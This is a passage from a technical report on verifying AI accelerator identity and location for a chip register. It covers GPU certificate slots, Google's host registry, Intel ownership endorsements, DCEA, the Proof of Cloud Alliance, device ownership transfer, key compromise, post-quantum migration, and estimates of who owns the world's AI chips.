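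In *device-identity-provisioning*, Damato (2026) proposed that a request for key number 0, which no real key uses, return a signed list of all the device's keys. The revised proposal would require the signature and rename the envelope-signed request an "attested CSR". The Open Compute Project had not adopted it by 11 June 2026. Caliptra's documents already use both names, and its slot guide relies on a command for finding the owner's slot. That command appears in Damato's 2025 proposal but not in the January draft. Two products that claim to follow the specification may therefore not yet work with the same software.

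### Which GPUs accept an operator certificate today?

As far as NVIDIA's material shows, no current GPU has publicly documented support for a customer's own certificate chain. The closest examples are NVIDIA's network devices. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing* states that the ConnectX-8 network card keeps NVIDIA's chain in slot 0 and lets customers put their own in other slots. NVIDIA says the same of BlueField-3, a network card with its own processors.

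We can't assume the same of the GPUs beside them, because the devices that NVIDIA lists in the introduction to this documentation are network cards and switches. NVIDIA's separate external roots of trust, as mentioned earlier, don't accept anyone else's certificates. The public instructions are incomplete even for the cards that do. NVIDIA (2025) lists the SPDM commands that its network devices support, but the list omits GET_CSR and SET_CERTIFICATE, so customers presumably install their chains with some other tool.

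In NVIDIA's open-source GPU driver, a version of the *SPDM Object Module* with a 2024 copyright date always opens its secure session with the GPU using the default certificate slot. It accepts any certificate chain at that stage, because a separate verifier is supposed to check it. The GPU may have other usable slots, but that session would not use an operator certificate stored in one of them.

Future GPUs may well be different. Blocker and colleagues list GET_CSR and SET_CERTIFICATE among the commands that accelerators must support. However, their draft is only version 0.5. It requires SPDM 1.1 and only recommends SPDM 1.2, the version under which it places SET_CERTIFICATE, so a chipmaker could conclude that the command is optional. OpenPRoT requires both commands in devices that use its firmware, and Caliptra's slot guide requires SPDM 1.3 or later. A GPU with Caliptra would have suitable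 keys, but its maker would still have to provide the commands and open the certificate slots.

For AMD's and Intel's accelerators, a register keeper should treat support as unconfirmed until the maker documents it for the exact model. If an operator presents its own certificate for a server with current GPUs, the certificate quite possibly belongs to the motherboard's anchor or a network card. The auditor can find out by sending a challenge under that certificate and checking which device signed the reply.

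## Letting an outsider check that a chip is in an operator's data centre

A challenge can show an auditor which device signed a reply, but not where the device was at the time. An Intel server processor produces the same kind of attestation in a Google data centre as in someone's basement. The attestation covers the processor's model, its microcode version and the software it started. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach point out in *Mind the Gap* that it contains no evidence of the processor's location.

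Customers of confidential virtual machines began to worry about this gap when researchers showed that people with physical access to a server can cheaply extract the keys that sign its attestations. Those customers want to know that their server is in a guarded building. A register keeper needs the same information to record each chip's location and holder.

The four main remedies each combine a chipmaker's certificate with someone's assurance about the machine, usually the operator's. Their designers had server CPUs in mind, not GPUs, and none involves an outsider checking a signature from Titan, Cerberus or a Nitro card.

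An operator's signature on an attestation result doesn't by itself show that the chip is in the operator's data centre. MITRE's *CRAF Annex B Provider Attestation Service Architecture* (2026), a public-review draft, describes cloud services that take a virtual machine's raw hardware report, check it against the chipmaker's certificates and return a signed token. A token signed by Microsoft might show only that a report from Intel hardware is valid. An auditor has to find out whether the service would also accept a report from a machine outside the cloud. *TEE engineering Part 1*, a 2024 post on the forum of the blockchain research organisation Flashbots, listed this as something to investigate about Microsoft's service.

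### Google's public list of host machines

Google publishes a "confidential host registry" of servers that can run confidential virtual machines with Intel's TDX technology. Each of these servers has a Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a string of 32 hexadecimal characters. The PPID is in the Intel certificate that accompanies every quote, which is Intel's name for a signed attestation. Google's *TDX CVM attestation and provenance* is a walkthrough of the check, which an outsider could adapt like this:

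1. The auditor chooses 64 random bytes as a nonce, and the customer's software requests a quote that contains them.
2. The auditor checks the quote's signatures up to Intel's root, checks that Intel has not revoked the certificates, and compares the nonce.
3. The auditor reads the PPID from Intel's certificate and requests the file with that name from Google's registry.
4. If the file exists, the server is one that Google has listed as its own.

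The file contains only a location and a time. In Google's example, the location is "us-central1", a region with several zones, so it doesn't identify a building. The time is when Google last provisioned and verified the server's attestation certificates (17 February 2026 in the example), not when anyone last saw the server there.

A further check connects the quote to one virtual machine. Google puts a hash of the virtual machine's identity in a field of the quote:

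MR_OWNER = SHA384(instance number, project number, zone)

An auditor who knows these values can recompute the hash and detect a quote from someone else's virtual machine, as with PCR4 in an Amazon enclave document. Google's tool reads the values from inside the virtual machine, so an outside auditor would have to get them from the customer. Whoever runs the host presumably controls this field, so it's weak evidence until the PPID lookup has succeeded.

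The PPID is more useful for a register than Amazon's attestation documents, which don't identify any hardware. If twenty virtual machines return quotes with only three PPIDs, the register's keeper knows that they share hosts. But *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) describes the PPID as unique to the CPU, while Google uses it to identify the host. To count servers by PPID, a keeper would first need to ask Google how many PPIDs a two-processor server has.

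The registry also closes a gap that outsiders had complained about. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by an employee of the blockchain company Ritual, explained that anyone could download Google's published firmware, start it on their own Intel server and produce an attestation just like one from Google. The registry would have no record of that server's PPID. Flashbots has added this check to its verification software, where it takes a single web request.

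Google's example record has no signature, so the evidence that it is Google's is the web address it came from. Google could change or delete the record later, so the keeper should save a dated copy. A missing record is also hard to interpret, because the server could belong to someone else or Google might not have listed it.

### Intel's ownership tokens

Flashbots calls the registry a Google-specific solution and would prefer Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE), which any operator could issue. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by three Intel engineers (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026), defines the format. Each endorsement is a signed token claiming that a platform belongs to a particular owner if the platform's evidence contains a particular identifier.

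The identifier is the Platform Instance Identity (PIID), 16 or 32 bytes long. The platform generates it at installation and includes it in its quotes, and a factory reset replaces it. An operator and an auditor would use the token as follows:

1. The operator reads the PIID from the server's Intel certificate, its platform manifest or a quote.
2. The operator signs a token that contains the PIID, the owner's name, and a start and end date. Each token covers one platform.
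3. The auditor obtains a fresh quote and checks it up to Intel's root.
4. The auditor checks the token's signature up to a root certificate that the auditor already accepts as the operator's.
5. The auditor compares the two PIIDs in full and checks the dates. If everything agrees, the auditor can record the owner's name.

Step 4 needs the most care because Intel doesn't sign these tokens, and the draft doesn't establish an authority to decide who may issue them. Anyone with a signing key could make a token that names Microsoft as the owner of a server, and the auditor would detect a false one only if its signature didn't trace back to a root the auditor trusts. An operator may also have a provisioning company sign tokens on its behalf, and Bronk and colleagues leave it to the auditor to decide whether that is acceptable.

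A POE token is signed and dated, so a keeper can store it and show years later what the operator claimed. In this important respect, it is better evidence than a Google registry record. However, Intel's tool makes tokens valid for five years by default, and an operator could remove the machine long before its token expires.

Resetting the PIID could also make one server look like two. Each platform also has a permanent Processor Registration ID, but the first release of Intel's extraction tool reads it only from the platform manifest, according to *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, a post by the moderator Benny_Intel on Intel's forum. An auditor would therefore need the manifest from the operator to recognise a server after a reset.

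None of the big three operators appears to have published POE tokens for its fleet. The Ritual employee's essay blames slow adoption on Intel, which has described a later version that would put the endorsement inside the quote. The essay argues that sensible operators won't build a separate system they would soon have to discard. The essay also reports that nobody has announced an equivalent for AMD processors.

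### Tying the processor to the operator's TPM

A POE token identifies the server's owner but doesn't verify the host software, so someone could run an altered hypervisor on a server with a valid token. Rezabek and colleagues designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to address this. They trust the operator to guard its buildings and issue honest certificates, but they don't trust any of the software underneath the confidential virtual machine.

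They most want to prevent an attack in which someone starts a virtual machine on an Intel server in a basement and forwards its TPM requests to a legitimate server in a Google data centre. Intel's evidence and the TPM's are both genuine, so an auditor who checked them separately would accept both, even though they come from different places.

DCEA works in two settings. On an ordinary rented virtual machine, the operator runs the hypervisor and a virtual TPM, which Google Cloud's *Confidential VM attestation* lists as software that Google manages. Rezabek and colleagues acknowledge that the result then depends on the operator's integrity more than on hardware. On a bare-metal server, someone other than the operator may install the host software, and a physical TPM anchors the evidence. They built a prototype of the bare-metal version, which works like this:

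1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called TXT measures the hypervisor, the virtual TPM and a small attestation program. It records the results in registers 17 and 18 of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers hold the approved values. The physical TPM signs a hash of the public key.
3. The confidential virtual machine puts its own hash of that public key into its Intel report.
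4. The auditor sends a nonce and receives both sets of evidence. The auditor checks the Intel report up to Intel's root and the physical TPM's certificate up to the operator's root.
5. The auditor confirms that the hash in the Intel report belongs to the key that signed the virtual TPM's evidence, and that both sources report the same start-up measurements.

Rezabek and colleagues use the measurements only as a consistency check, because servers with the same software produce identical ones. The operator's certificate identifies the physical TPM, and the hash in step 3 connects the virtual machine to the virtual TPM.

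The hashes won't match if the attacker's basement server has a different virtual TPM key, and the key won't work if the attacker has altered the host software. But an attacker who forwards requests only needs to get the honest server to use its key, without moving the key, so the defence also seems to depend on the approved host software rejecting requests from other machines. An auditor would want to read that software, and Rezabek and colleagues say the hypervisor and BIOS should be open source so that outsiders can read them.

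The paper also gives a formal proof that DCEA is as secure as an ideal processor that could attest to being in the cloud, even if an attacker controls all the host software. The proof assumes that nobody tampers with the hardware and that the operator certifies only genuine TPMs on its own premises. A customer can reasonably make these assumptions, but a register keeper may be trying to find out whether they are true.

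The Google Cloud test was mainly a test of feasibility and speed. Rezabek and colleagues timed each operation 500 times:

| Operation | Approximate time |
|---|---|
| Signed report from a virtual TPM | 0.3 seconds |
| Signed report from a physical TPM | 0.55 seconds |
| Intel attestation on a Google virtual machine | 0.05 seconds |
| Intel attestation on a local bare-metal server | 1.1 seconds |
| Comparing the measurements | 0.2 seconds |

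The DCEA paper estimates a total of about 0.6 seconds, which fits a Google virtual machine with a virtual TPM. Adding the slower bare-metal figures gives nearly 1.9 seconds, which is still trivial for an audit. The paper doesn't report trying the two-machine attack on the prototype, so the case that DCEA would stop it rests on the paper's security analysis and proof.

Few operators could offer DCEA today. Of the five clouds that Rezabek and colleagues compared, only Google had both TDX confidential virtual machines and bare-metal TDX servers with a physical TPM. AMD's current technology lacks the run-time measurement registers that DCEA needs. The operator would also have to issue a certificate for each physical TPM, which Rezabek and colleagues describe as the main condition for adoption.

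A register's keeper should count the certificates of physical TPMs and ignore virtual TPM keys, since several virtual machines on one server may share a key. The keeper would also benefit from asking for the full evidence. To protect customers' privacy, Rezabek and colleagues suggest making the comparison inside the virtual machine and releasing only a yes or no. That would be enough for a bank's customer, but the keeper would have nothing to record in the register.

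### A register kept by outside witnesses

The Proof of Cloud Alliance, which describes itself as a vendor-neutral consortium, keeps a list of server processors and the buildings they are in. Neither the operator nor the chipmaker needs to sign the list. iExec's *Proof of Cloud* names eleven members, including iExec, Flashbots, Phala Network and Secret Network. Most of them are blockchain companies, and Google, Microsoft and Amazon are not among them.

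According to iExec, members inspect machines to confirm they are in professional data centres, with protections such as biometric locks and armed guards. Several members must then approve a public registry entry that links a processor's hardware identifier to a location. zkVerify (2025), another member, says the registry is append-only, so nobody should be able to delete an old entry unnoticed.

zkVerify also describes the Alliance's first attestation ceremony, which took place at the Devconnect conference and covered five machines at the hosting companies OVH and Leaseweb. The participants ran scripts prepared in advance, sent random challenges, verified the Intel quotes as they arrived, compared hashes of the results and exchanged files for later review. These steps are good evidence of which processors answered. They are weaker evidence of location, because zkVerify's list doesn't include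 anyone standing beside the servers. A keeper should ask who visited each site, when, and how they matched the processor in the rack to the one that answered.

After an inspection, other people can check a machine remotely. Proof of Cloud's *Confidential VM Quote Processing Server* explains that the Alliance's software verifies a quote and extracts the PPID from Intel evidence or the chip ID from AMD evidence. The software then checks this identifier against lists of approved and revoked machines. If the machine passes, the server signs a token containing the identifier, a label, the time and a hash of the quote.

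By default, one server signs the token alone, so an auditor who wants several members' agreement must request the multi-signature mode. The server isn't told which nonce the auditor sent, so the auditor still has to check it. The Alliance also relies on its members in less visible ways. For example, the code in Proof of Cloud's verifiers sends Intel quotes to a service run by Phala, a member that sells confidential computing.

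The Ritual employee's essay objects that human witnesses have to verify each processor, which doesn't scale, and that the public registry had no search interface at the time of writing. The Alliance plans a second level of checking based on DCEA and a third with continuous monitoring, but had deployed neither. Its members also have a commercial interest in a list that makes their own services look trustworthy. Still, this is the only one of the remedies that can produce evidence an operator didn't write, and a government inspectorate could use the method at a sample of sites.

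| Remedy | Who signs | What the auditor matches | Whom the auditor must trust | What remains unproved, besides the GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's registry | Intel signs the quote, and Google publishes an unsigned record | PPID | Intel, and Google's list | The building, and whether the server is still there |
| POE | Intel's chain covers the quote, and the operator or its agent signs the token | PIID | Intel, and the signer's keys and inventory | The building and the host software |
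| DCEA | Intel's chain covers the report, and the operator certifies the TPM | Key hash and start-up measurements | Intel, the operator's physical security and its certificates | Whether the operator has moved the server |
| Proof of Cloud Alliance | The chipmaker's chain covers the quote, and one or more members sign the token | PPID or AMD chip ID | The chipmaker, the witnesses and the members' servers | What has happened since the inspection |

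### Can an operator vouch for its own fleet?

With Google's registry, POE and DCEA, the operator certifies its own machines. A reader of the Ritual employee's essay objected, asking whether the conclusion was that "we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The employee replied that the known attacks require the attacker to have possession of the server, and that an operator's endorsement is evidence that the attacker doesn't.

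That is a good answer when the auditor doubts one of the operator's customers, as with Amazon's attestation documents. Rezabek and colleagues go further and treat the data centre as a "disinterested, mutually trusted third party", because a company caught tampering with servers would lose far more than it gained.

When a register keeper audits Google, Google has an interest in the result. If Google moved a server to another country without updating the region in the server's record, the lookup would still succeed. If Google left a thousand servers out of the registry, the keeper would have no quotes from them and no PPIDs to look up.

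Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach defend operators' claims, arguing that they make the operator "an accountable participant in the attestation chain". Customers already rely on the operator's honesty, and a signed claim at least makes the operator state its position. The essay quotes Dionna Glaze, a former Google engineer who worked on confidential computing, as saying that one whistleblower could destroy a cloud company that stole from its customers.

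This reply has some force when a signed claim is specific enough to be proved false. An inspector can check a POE token that names a server's owner, and if two companies issue tokens for the same PIID with overlapping dates, the keeper knows to investigate. But accountability also requires a realistic chance that a false claim will be discovered and penalised. The essay warns that the commercial argument depends on the legal setting, since a government can compel a cloud company to cooperate in secret. If the operator's own government wanted the chips hidden, a threat to the operator's reputation might not matter much.

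Accountability helps least when an operator leaves a server off the list, because the operator has then signed nothing false. The keeper would need a signed and dated statement that the list is complete, with the total number of accelerators at each site, to make the operator answerable for its whole fleet. Inspectors could then check a sample of these totals by counting. Without such a statement, the keeper would be wrong to infer anything from a server's absence from the list.

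### What a GPU version would need

All four remedies identify the host, so they would give the same answer for a server with eight GPUs, six or none.

A GPU version should start with an identifier that the GPU can prove, such as the permanent key inside an H100, which NVIDIA certifies. The operator would then have to sign a claim about that key. The claim could contain a hash of the GPU's public identity key, the identifier of its host, the site and two dates.

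The current POE format can't hold this claim because it allows only one condition, an Intel platform's PIID, and one piece of information about it, the owner's name. Bronk and colleagues require anyone who needs more to publish a separate format. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach think other chipmakers could adopt the POE approach, so NVIDIA or a standards body could define a version for GPUs.

The auditor would also need fresh evidence that connects the GPU to the host. CENSUS's *Challenging the boundaries of CC* evaluated confidential virtual machines with H100s on Google Cloud, using Intel's verification service for the processor and NVIDIA's for the GPU. Two separate passes could still come from machines in different places, much like the genuine but mismatched evidence that DCEA tries to detect. One way to join them would be for the software in the virtual machine to collect the GPUs' signed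 replies and put a hash in the 64-byte field that Intel's quote reserves for the user's data:

report data = SHA512(nonce ‖ GPU replies)

The auditor would recompute the hash, check every GPU's signature, and confirm from the measurements that approved software had collected the replies. This would tie the GPUs' replies to one processor's quote. But as with Google's attestation policy, the host could forward messages to a distant GPU unless the auditor could limit the distance, for example by measuring signal delay.

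A virtual machine can collect replies only from the GPUs assigned to it. If a customer rents two of a server's eight GPUs, the other six will be missing, as will idle GPUs and those in ordinary virtual machines. A register needs all of them, so the operator's management system would have to collect replies from every GPU in the server. Google's signed attestation policy could provide the list of GPUs to expect, if Google included them in the policy and let outsiders see it.

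The GPU claim should also work with any host processor. Google's TPU 8tx has AMD host processors, for which there is no POE token, and other accelerators may be paired with other companies' processors. If the operator signs for the accelerator's own key, the auditor can at least check who claims the accelerator without needing a scheme that supports the CPU.

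## Keeping identities correct through repair, resale and key failure

An operator's signed statement about a chip can become false when the hardware moves, even though the signature stays valid. In the example server, a technician replaced GPU C in position 3 with GPU J. C may still work, so a register has to record where it goes next.

Suppose again that C contains Caliptra and has two certificates, one from the chipmaker for its IDevID key and one from the operator for its LDevID key. The LDevID key also depends on any random bits the owner has burned into the fuses.

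### Expiry, revocation and deactivation

A certificate expires on the date its issuer wrote into it. The issuer can also revoke it for good, but a verifier learns of this only by checking the issuer's revocation list. The Open Compute Project distinguishes both from deactivation, which happens inside the device. When the firmware or another input to a key changes, the device can no longer authenticate with that key's certificate. If the input returns to its earlier value, the device derives the same key and the certificate works again.

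Suppose the operator had instead certified a key that depends on C's first firmware, version 5. The operator later finds a flaw and installs version 6, which deactivates the certificate. If someone then reinstalls version 5, the certificate works again, and C can use it while running the flawed firmware. To prevent this, the operator also has to revoke the certificate. Titan's version-bound keys address a similar rollback.

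An auditor can't detect deactivation by reading a certificate file, because the dates and the issuer's signature are still valid and the certificate isn't on any revocation list. A challenge will fail, but it would fail in the same way if a different GPU were in the slot. The auditor should therefore challenge C under the chipmaker's certificate before marking it as missing. If C passes, it is still there and one of its other keys has changed.

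### Where GPU C goes next

The operator's certificate for LDevID doesn't depend on firmware, so it survives updates. It also survives most of what can happen to C physically:

| Step | Chipmaker's certificate | Operator's certificate | What the register should record |
|---|---|---|---|
| A technician puts C on the spares shelf | Verifies, and should | Verifies, and should | C in storage, J in position 3, and the date |
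| The operator returns C to the maker | Verifies, and should | Verifies, but shouldn't count as evidence that the operator has C | Who has C, and when it left |
| The operator sells C | Verifies, and should | Verifies until it expires or the operator revokes it, but shouldn't | The buyer, the handover date and the revocation |
| The last owner scraps C | Verifies on paper, but shouldn't | Verifies on paper if nobody has revoked it, but shouldn't | Who witnessed the destruction, and C's public keys |

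Revocation doesn't suit a repair, because C may be back in three weeks. The register's keeper could instead mark the operator's certificate as suspended and challenge C again when it returns. The maker might send back a different GPU, or put a new processor on C's old board, in which case the board's serial number could stay the same while the key changes. The new processor needs its own row, and C's row should stay open until the maker accounts for the old processor.

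After a sale, C keeps its IDevID key, so a certificate from the buyer belongs in C's existing row. The Open Compute Project considers renewable identities like Caliptra's well suited to resale because a new owner isn't stuck with the previous owner's identity. The buyer could renew C's identity by burning more random bits into its fuses, if there is room, which would permanently deactivate the old operator certificate. If the buyer doesn't do this and the seller forgets to revoke that certificate, C will continue to authenticate as the seller's property after it has moved to the buyer's building.

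Scrapping is the easiest step to fake, because an operator can hide a GPU and report it as shredded, and in either case the GPU won't answer a challenge. A witness could challenge C immediately before watching it go into the shredder, to confirm that the key belongs to the object being destroyed. The register should keep C's public keys permanently. If a fresh signature ever verifies against one of them, either C survived or somebody copied its secrets.

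### Device Ownership Transfer

C's new owner may also want control over the firmware it runs. The Open Compute Project's Device Ownership Transfer (DOT) specification, by NVIDIA engineers Hillier and Zhang, describes how an owner can make a device require the owner's signature on firmware, in addition to any signature by the chipmaker. Despite its name, DOT governs only who may authorise firmware and does not record legal ownership. A tenant can hold the key that authorises firmware while the device's owner holds the key that locks it in place.

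The design uses two key pairs. The code authentication key checks the owner's signature on firmware, and the locking key controls changes to the code authentication key. The device stores the public keys and the owner keeps the private ones. A new device is "uninitialized" and relies on the chipmaker's keys. An owner can then choose one of three modes:

- **Volatile:** The device forgets the code authentication key when it loses power, so the operator's equipment has to send the key again at every start.
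- **Mutable Locking:** The device keeps both keys permanently and accepts a different code authentication key only with a signature from the locking key.
- **DOT Disabled:** The owner installs a locking key alone. The chipmaker's keys continue to check the firmware, and nobody can install a code authentication key without unlocking the device.

To lock a device, an owner installs a code authentication key in volatile mode and then adds the locking key. If C is in Mutable Locking mode, the operator releases it before a sale like this:

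1. The server's management controller or platform root of trust requests a challenge value from C.
2. The operator signs the value offline with the private locking key and returns it.
3. C checks the signature, erases the locking key and moves the code authentication key to volatile memory.
4. C loses power, forgets the remaining key and is uninitialized again.

When locking a device, the owner chooses whether the challenge will be a random number, an identifier unique to the device or a fixed value. The fixed value is the weakest choice because anyone who recorded one signed reply could presumably use it to unlock every device with the same locking key and fixed value.

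Operators also lose keys, or send back broken devices that are still locked. Hillier and Zhang therefore give the chipmaker an override. The chipmaker signs a random challenge with its own key, and the device returns to the uninitialized state without the owner's permission. A chipmaker may let owners turn this off, but if an owner then loses the locking key, the device could be beyond repair. A register shouldn't treat the disappearance of an operator's keys as evidence of a sale, because the chipmaker may have used the override to repair the device.

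When an owner decommissions a device, DOT calls for erasing both owner keys, but its list of things to erase doesn't include operator certificates or the random bits in the fuses. C could therefore complete the process and still authenticate under the operator's root.

A Caliptra chip may also have a hash of an owner's firmware key in its fuses. According to CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra Manufacturer Control Unit (MCU) Firmware and SDK*, the chip uses this hash whenever DOT doesn't supply an owner key, and DOT can't revoke or replace it. A buyer should check the fuses for such a hash. The buyer should also check the firmware version, because a transfer resets the minimum permitted version to the chipmaker's baseline, which may be older than the seller's minimum.

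DOT can still give a register useful hints. A device can report its mode and a hash of each owner key, and Hillier and Zhang recommend including both in attestations. A new locking key is a good reason to ask whether C has changed hands, but it isn't proof, since an operator may change its own keys and the same key may be on thousands of GPUs.

DOT also lets the first person to reach an uninitialized device take control of it. Hillier and Zhang accept this risk because requiring permission for every transfer would be a heavy burden for a large cloud. They rely on attestation and recovery to deal with a thief who locks devices in transit.

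OpenTitan's *Ownership Transfer* describes a stricter design, in which the previous owner or the chip's creator must sign the new owner's keys. During the transfer, the chip generates a new secret and derives a new owner identity from it. Between owners, it attests only that it is unlocked. This design would suit a register better, because the seller's identity doesn't pass to the buyer with the chip. But if an owner loses the key, the chip's creator can't unlock the chip for them.

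OpenTitan also numbers each chip's successive owners with a counter that only goes up. If attestations included that number, the register's keeper, having last seen owner 3 and now seeing owner 5, would know the register had missed a transfer. But even a properly signed transfer concerns only keys, so a seller could sign over a chip without shipping it.

### How long can a removed machine keep passing?

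Operators' statements about whole servers go out of date in the same way. Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach describe a data centre operator that removes a server after endorsing it. The server keeps its identifier and can still prove from anywhere that it is "in the cloud", until the endorsement expires or the operator corrects its inventory.

In a hypothetical case, a server leaves its operator's fleet at the start of day 1. One auditor relies on a signed endorsement, such as a Platform Ownership Endorsement, valid until the end of day 90. Another looks the server up in an online registry, which the operator corrects at the end of each day.

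| When the operator records the removal | Days the endorsement still passes | Days the registry entry still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 90 | 1 |
| Day 30 | 90 | 30 |
| Never | 90, if the operator doesn't renew it | No limit |

If ten servers left every day, each with 90 days remaining on its endorsement, about 900 departed servers would hold valid endorsements at any time. With Intel's default of five years, more than 18,000 would. The registry, if corrected promptly each day, would wrongly list at most ten.

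The registry is much better than the endorsement if the operator keeps good records, but worse if the operator is careless, because the endorsement stops working even if nobody remembers the server. An operator could combine the two by publishing a daily list of revoked endorsements, provided auditors check it.

Endorsements that expire sooner also help, but they require more signing. A fleet of 90,000 servers needs about 1,000 signatures a day with 90-day endorsements and 90,000 a day with one-day endorsements. A computer can easily produce that many, but confirming that each server is still there is harder. Shorter endorsements don't help if the operator renews them automatically from an old inventory.

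None of this stops an operator from deliberately removing a server and then renewing its endorsement or leaving its registry entry in place. To address this, a register could require an inspector's visit before accepting a renewal, at least for a random sample of servers. An honest operator can reset the platform before the server leaves, which immediately gives the server a new identifier that the old endorsement doesn't cover.

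### If someone steals an authority's key

Someone who steals a chipmaker's root signing key can issue certificates for GPUs that don't exist. These forgeries pass the same signature checks as real certificates, so the register's keeper needs another way to tell them apart. The best way is to check a record of which public keys the register held before the theft.

For a GPU already in the register, the keeper can send a challenge and check the reply with the stored public key. The chipmaker's root isn't needed, because the reply shows that the GPU holds the same key as before. Operator certificates issued before the theft also remain useful, as the Open Compute Project intended. A genuine GPU that nobody had registered is harder to verify, because its certificate looks just like a forgery. The keeper would have to wait for the chipmaker to check its factory records or for someone to inspect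 the GPU.

The chipmaker doesn't need to replace every GPU, because the private keys inside them are still secret. It can create a new root and sign new certificates for the same public keys. Even if a GPU's slot 0 is read-only, the chipmaker can send the new certificate to the register as a file.

Someone who stole a firmware-signing key could write firmware that real GPUs accept. CHIPS Alliance's Caliptra has fuses for revoking the manufacturer's firmware keys, with four bits for elliptic-curve keys and 32 for one type of post-quantum key. If each bit retires one key, a chipmaker can't revoke keys very often. The fuses don't affect the certificates that identify devices.

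If the thief has the operator's root key instead, the chipmaker's certificates can still be used to tell real GPUs from fakes. But the thief can certify a smuggled GPU as the operator's, or sign an inventory that lists C in a server it left months ago. Chipmakers can't correct these false records because they don't know which GPUs the operator has.

The Open Compute Project's provisioning draft discusses a compromised chipmaker but not a compromised operator. The recovery would probably go like this:

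1. The operator creates a new root and publishes the earliest date on which the theft could have happened.
2. It challenges each GPU through slot 0, using the chipmaker's certificates, and compares the results with a physical count.
3. It signs new certificates for the GPUs' existing LDevID keys and replaces the old inventories.
4. It revokes everything under the old root. The keeper retains only the old statements that reached the register before the published date, as historical evidence.

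An operator could abuse step 4 by announcing a theft and blaming the thief for an old inventory that had become embarrassing. The keeper can guard against this by giving the operator a signed, dated receipt when each inventory arrives and asking the operator to confirm the contents then.

If a thief took both roots, the register would have to rely on stored public keys and inspections. Two separate thefts are unlikely, but a failure in the mathematics behind the cryptography could have much the same effect.

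### If a signature algorithm weakens

A signature algorithm fails if somebody finds a practical way to forge signatures or to calculate a private key from the public one. Physical security doesn't help, because the attacker never needs to touch the hardware. If the chipmaker and the operator use the same algorithm, both of C's certificates fail together. A public register of device keys would then give attackers a list of targets.

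This concern became more pressing on 5 December 2026, when Anthropic and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The companies did not name the algorithms. They said the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public and do not extend to the post-quantum standards from NIST, the US standards institute, which use different mathematics. Both companies are moving their own systems to those standards by mid-2027, several years earlier than planned.

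A keeper can't tell from this whether any particular device certificate is safe. The sensible response is to find out which algorithm each certificate uses and whether the hardware can switch to another.

The NSA (2026), the US signals intelligence agency, warned on 2 December that hardware roots of trust may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase, and that some equipment may need replacing. Otto (2026) reports in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* that new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January, and that federal agencies must finish their transition by 2030. Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026) lists Amazon, Google and Microsoft among eight companies that support a faster move, but it contains no commitment about Titan, Cerberus or Nitro.

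A certificate authority can switch to a post-quantum algorithm without modifying the devices. It creates a post-quantum root and signs new certificates for the old device keys. This prevents forged certificates, but protecting the device keys themselves requires suitable hardware and code on the chip.

| System | Can it check firmware with a post-quantum signature? | Can it sign for its own identity with one? |
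|---|---|---|
| Caliptra 1.x | Yes | No support listed |
| Caliptra 2.0 | Yes | Yes |
| First OpenTitan part | Yes | No, Google plans this for the second generation |

The Caliptra entries come from the roadmap in CHIPS Alliance's *Caliptra*. Version 1.x supports LMS, a hash-based signature scheme, for firmware. Version 2.0 adds ML-DSA-87, one of NIST's post-quantum signature schemes, and also uses it for the device's identity. These are versions of a design, so an auditor still has to ask which one a chipmaker built into a given product. An owner probably can't upgrade a 1.x chip to a 2.0 identity, because code fixed in the silicon controls the first identity keys.

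OpenTitan's ownership commands have a similar limitation. In the transfer design, elliptic-curve signatures authenticate both the unlock command and the new owner's keys. The signed message has a field for the algorithm, but this version of the specification allows only one value. If that algorithm were broken, an attacker could forge a transfer even on a chip that checks its boot firmware with a post-quantum signature.

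No public source confirms that any operator anchor or accelerator now in service can switch its identity to a new algorithm in the field. Amazon's attestation documents may be the easiest to change, because the hypervisor signs them under short-lived certificates. Amazon would still have to publish a new root, and everyone who verifies the documents would have to update their software.

New attacks can weaken post-quantum algorithms too. In CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), a group of cryptographers examined a separate result from Anthropic, a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-DSA. The attack currently needs vastly more computation than earlier ones, which were already impractical, but the group expects improvements. It recommends continuing the transition to post-quantum cryptography, combining schemes with different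 mathematical foundations, and making each scheme easy to replace.

Caliptra follows some of this advice. The manufacturer has an elliptic-curve key and a post-quantum key for firmware, and CHIPS Alliance lets the chip's builder choose ML-DSA or LMS for the post-quantum key. The choice is stored in fuses, so the owner probably can't change it if the chosen scheme weakens.

A register will have to move to new algorithms while it still holds thousands of old keys. A GPU that gets a post-quantum identity alongside its old one has another public key, which could again make one chip look like two. The keeper should have the GPU sign the new public key with the old key, much as an operator does with an envelope-signed certificate request, and store the result. This has to happen while the old algorithm is still secure, because anyone who can later forge the old signature could attach their own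 key to C's record.

Old evidence also needs protection. Once a signature algorithm is broken, a forger could produce an attestation that appears to come from C and to be several years old. The keeper can prepare by hashing the whole archive now, signing the hash with a post-quantum algorithm and giving dated copies to several outside organisations. If someone later added a forged document to the archive, the archive would no longer match the hash.

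## Which AI chips the operators' hardware reaches

These precautions help only with chips that an operator has enrolled. Many AI chips never enter a Google, Microsoft or Amazon data centre, and most smuggled chips seem to come from this group.

### What share the three operators hold

*AI Chip Owners*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, is a running estimate of who owns the world's AI chips, based on vendors' disclosures, analysts' figures and press reports. It measures computing power in units of one NVIDIA H100, so a Google TPUv7 counts as about 2.3.

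By that measure, Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the total at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* puts Google's share at about 25%, roughly three quarters of it TPUs.

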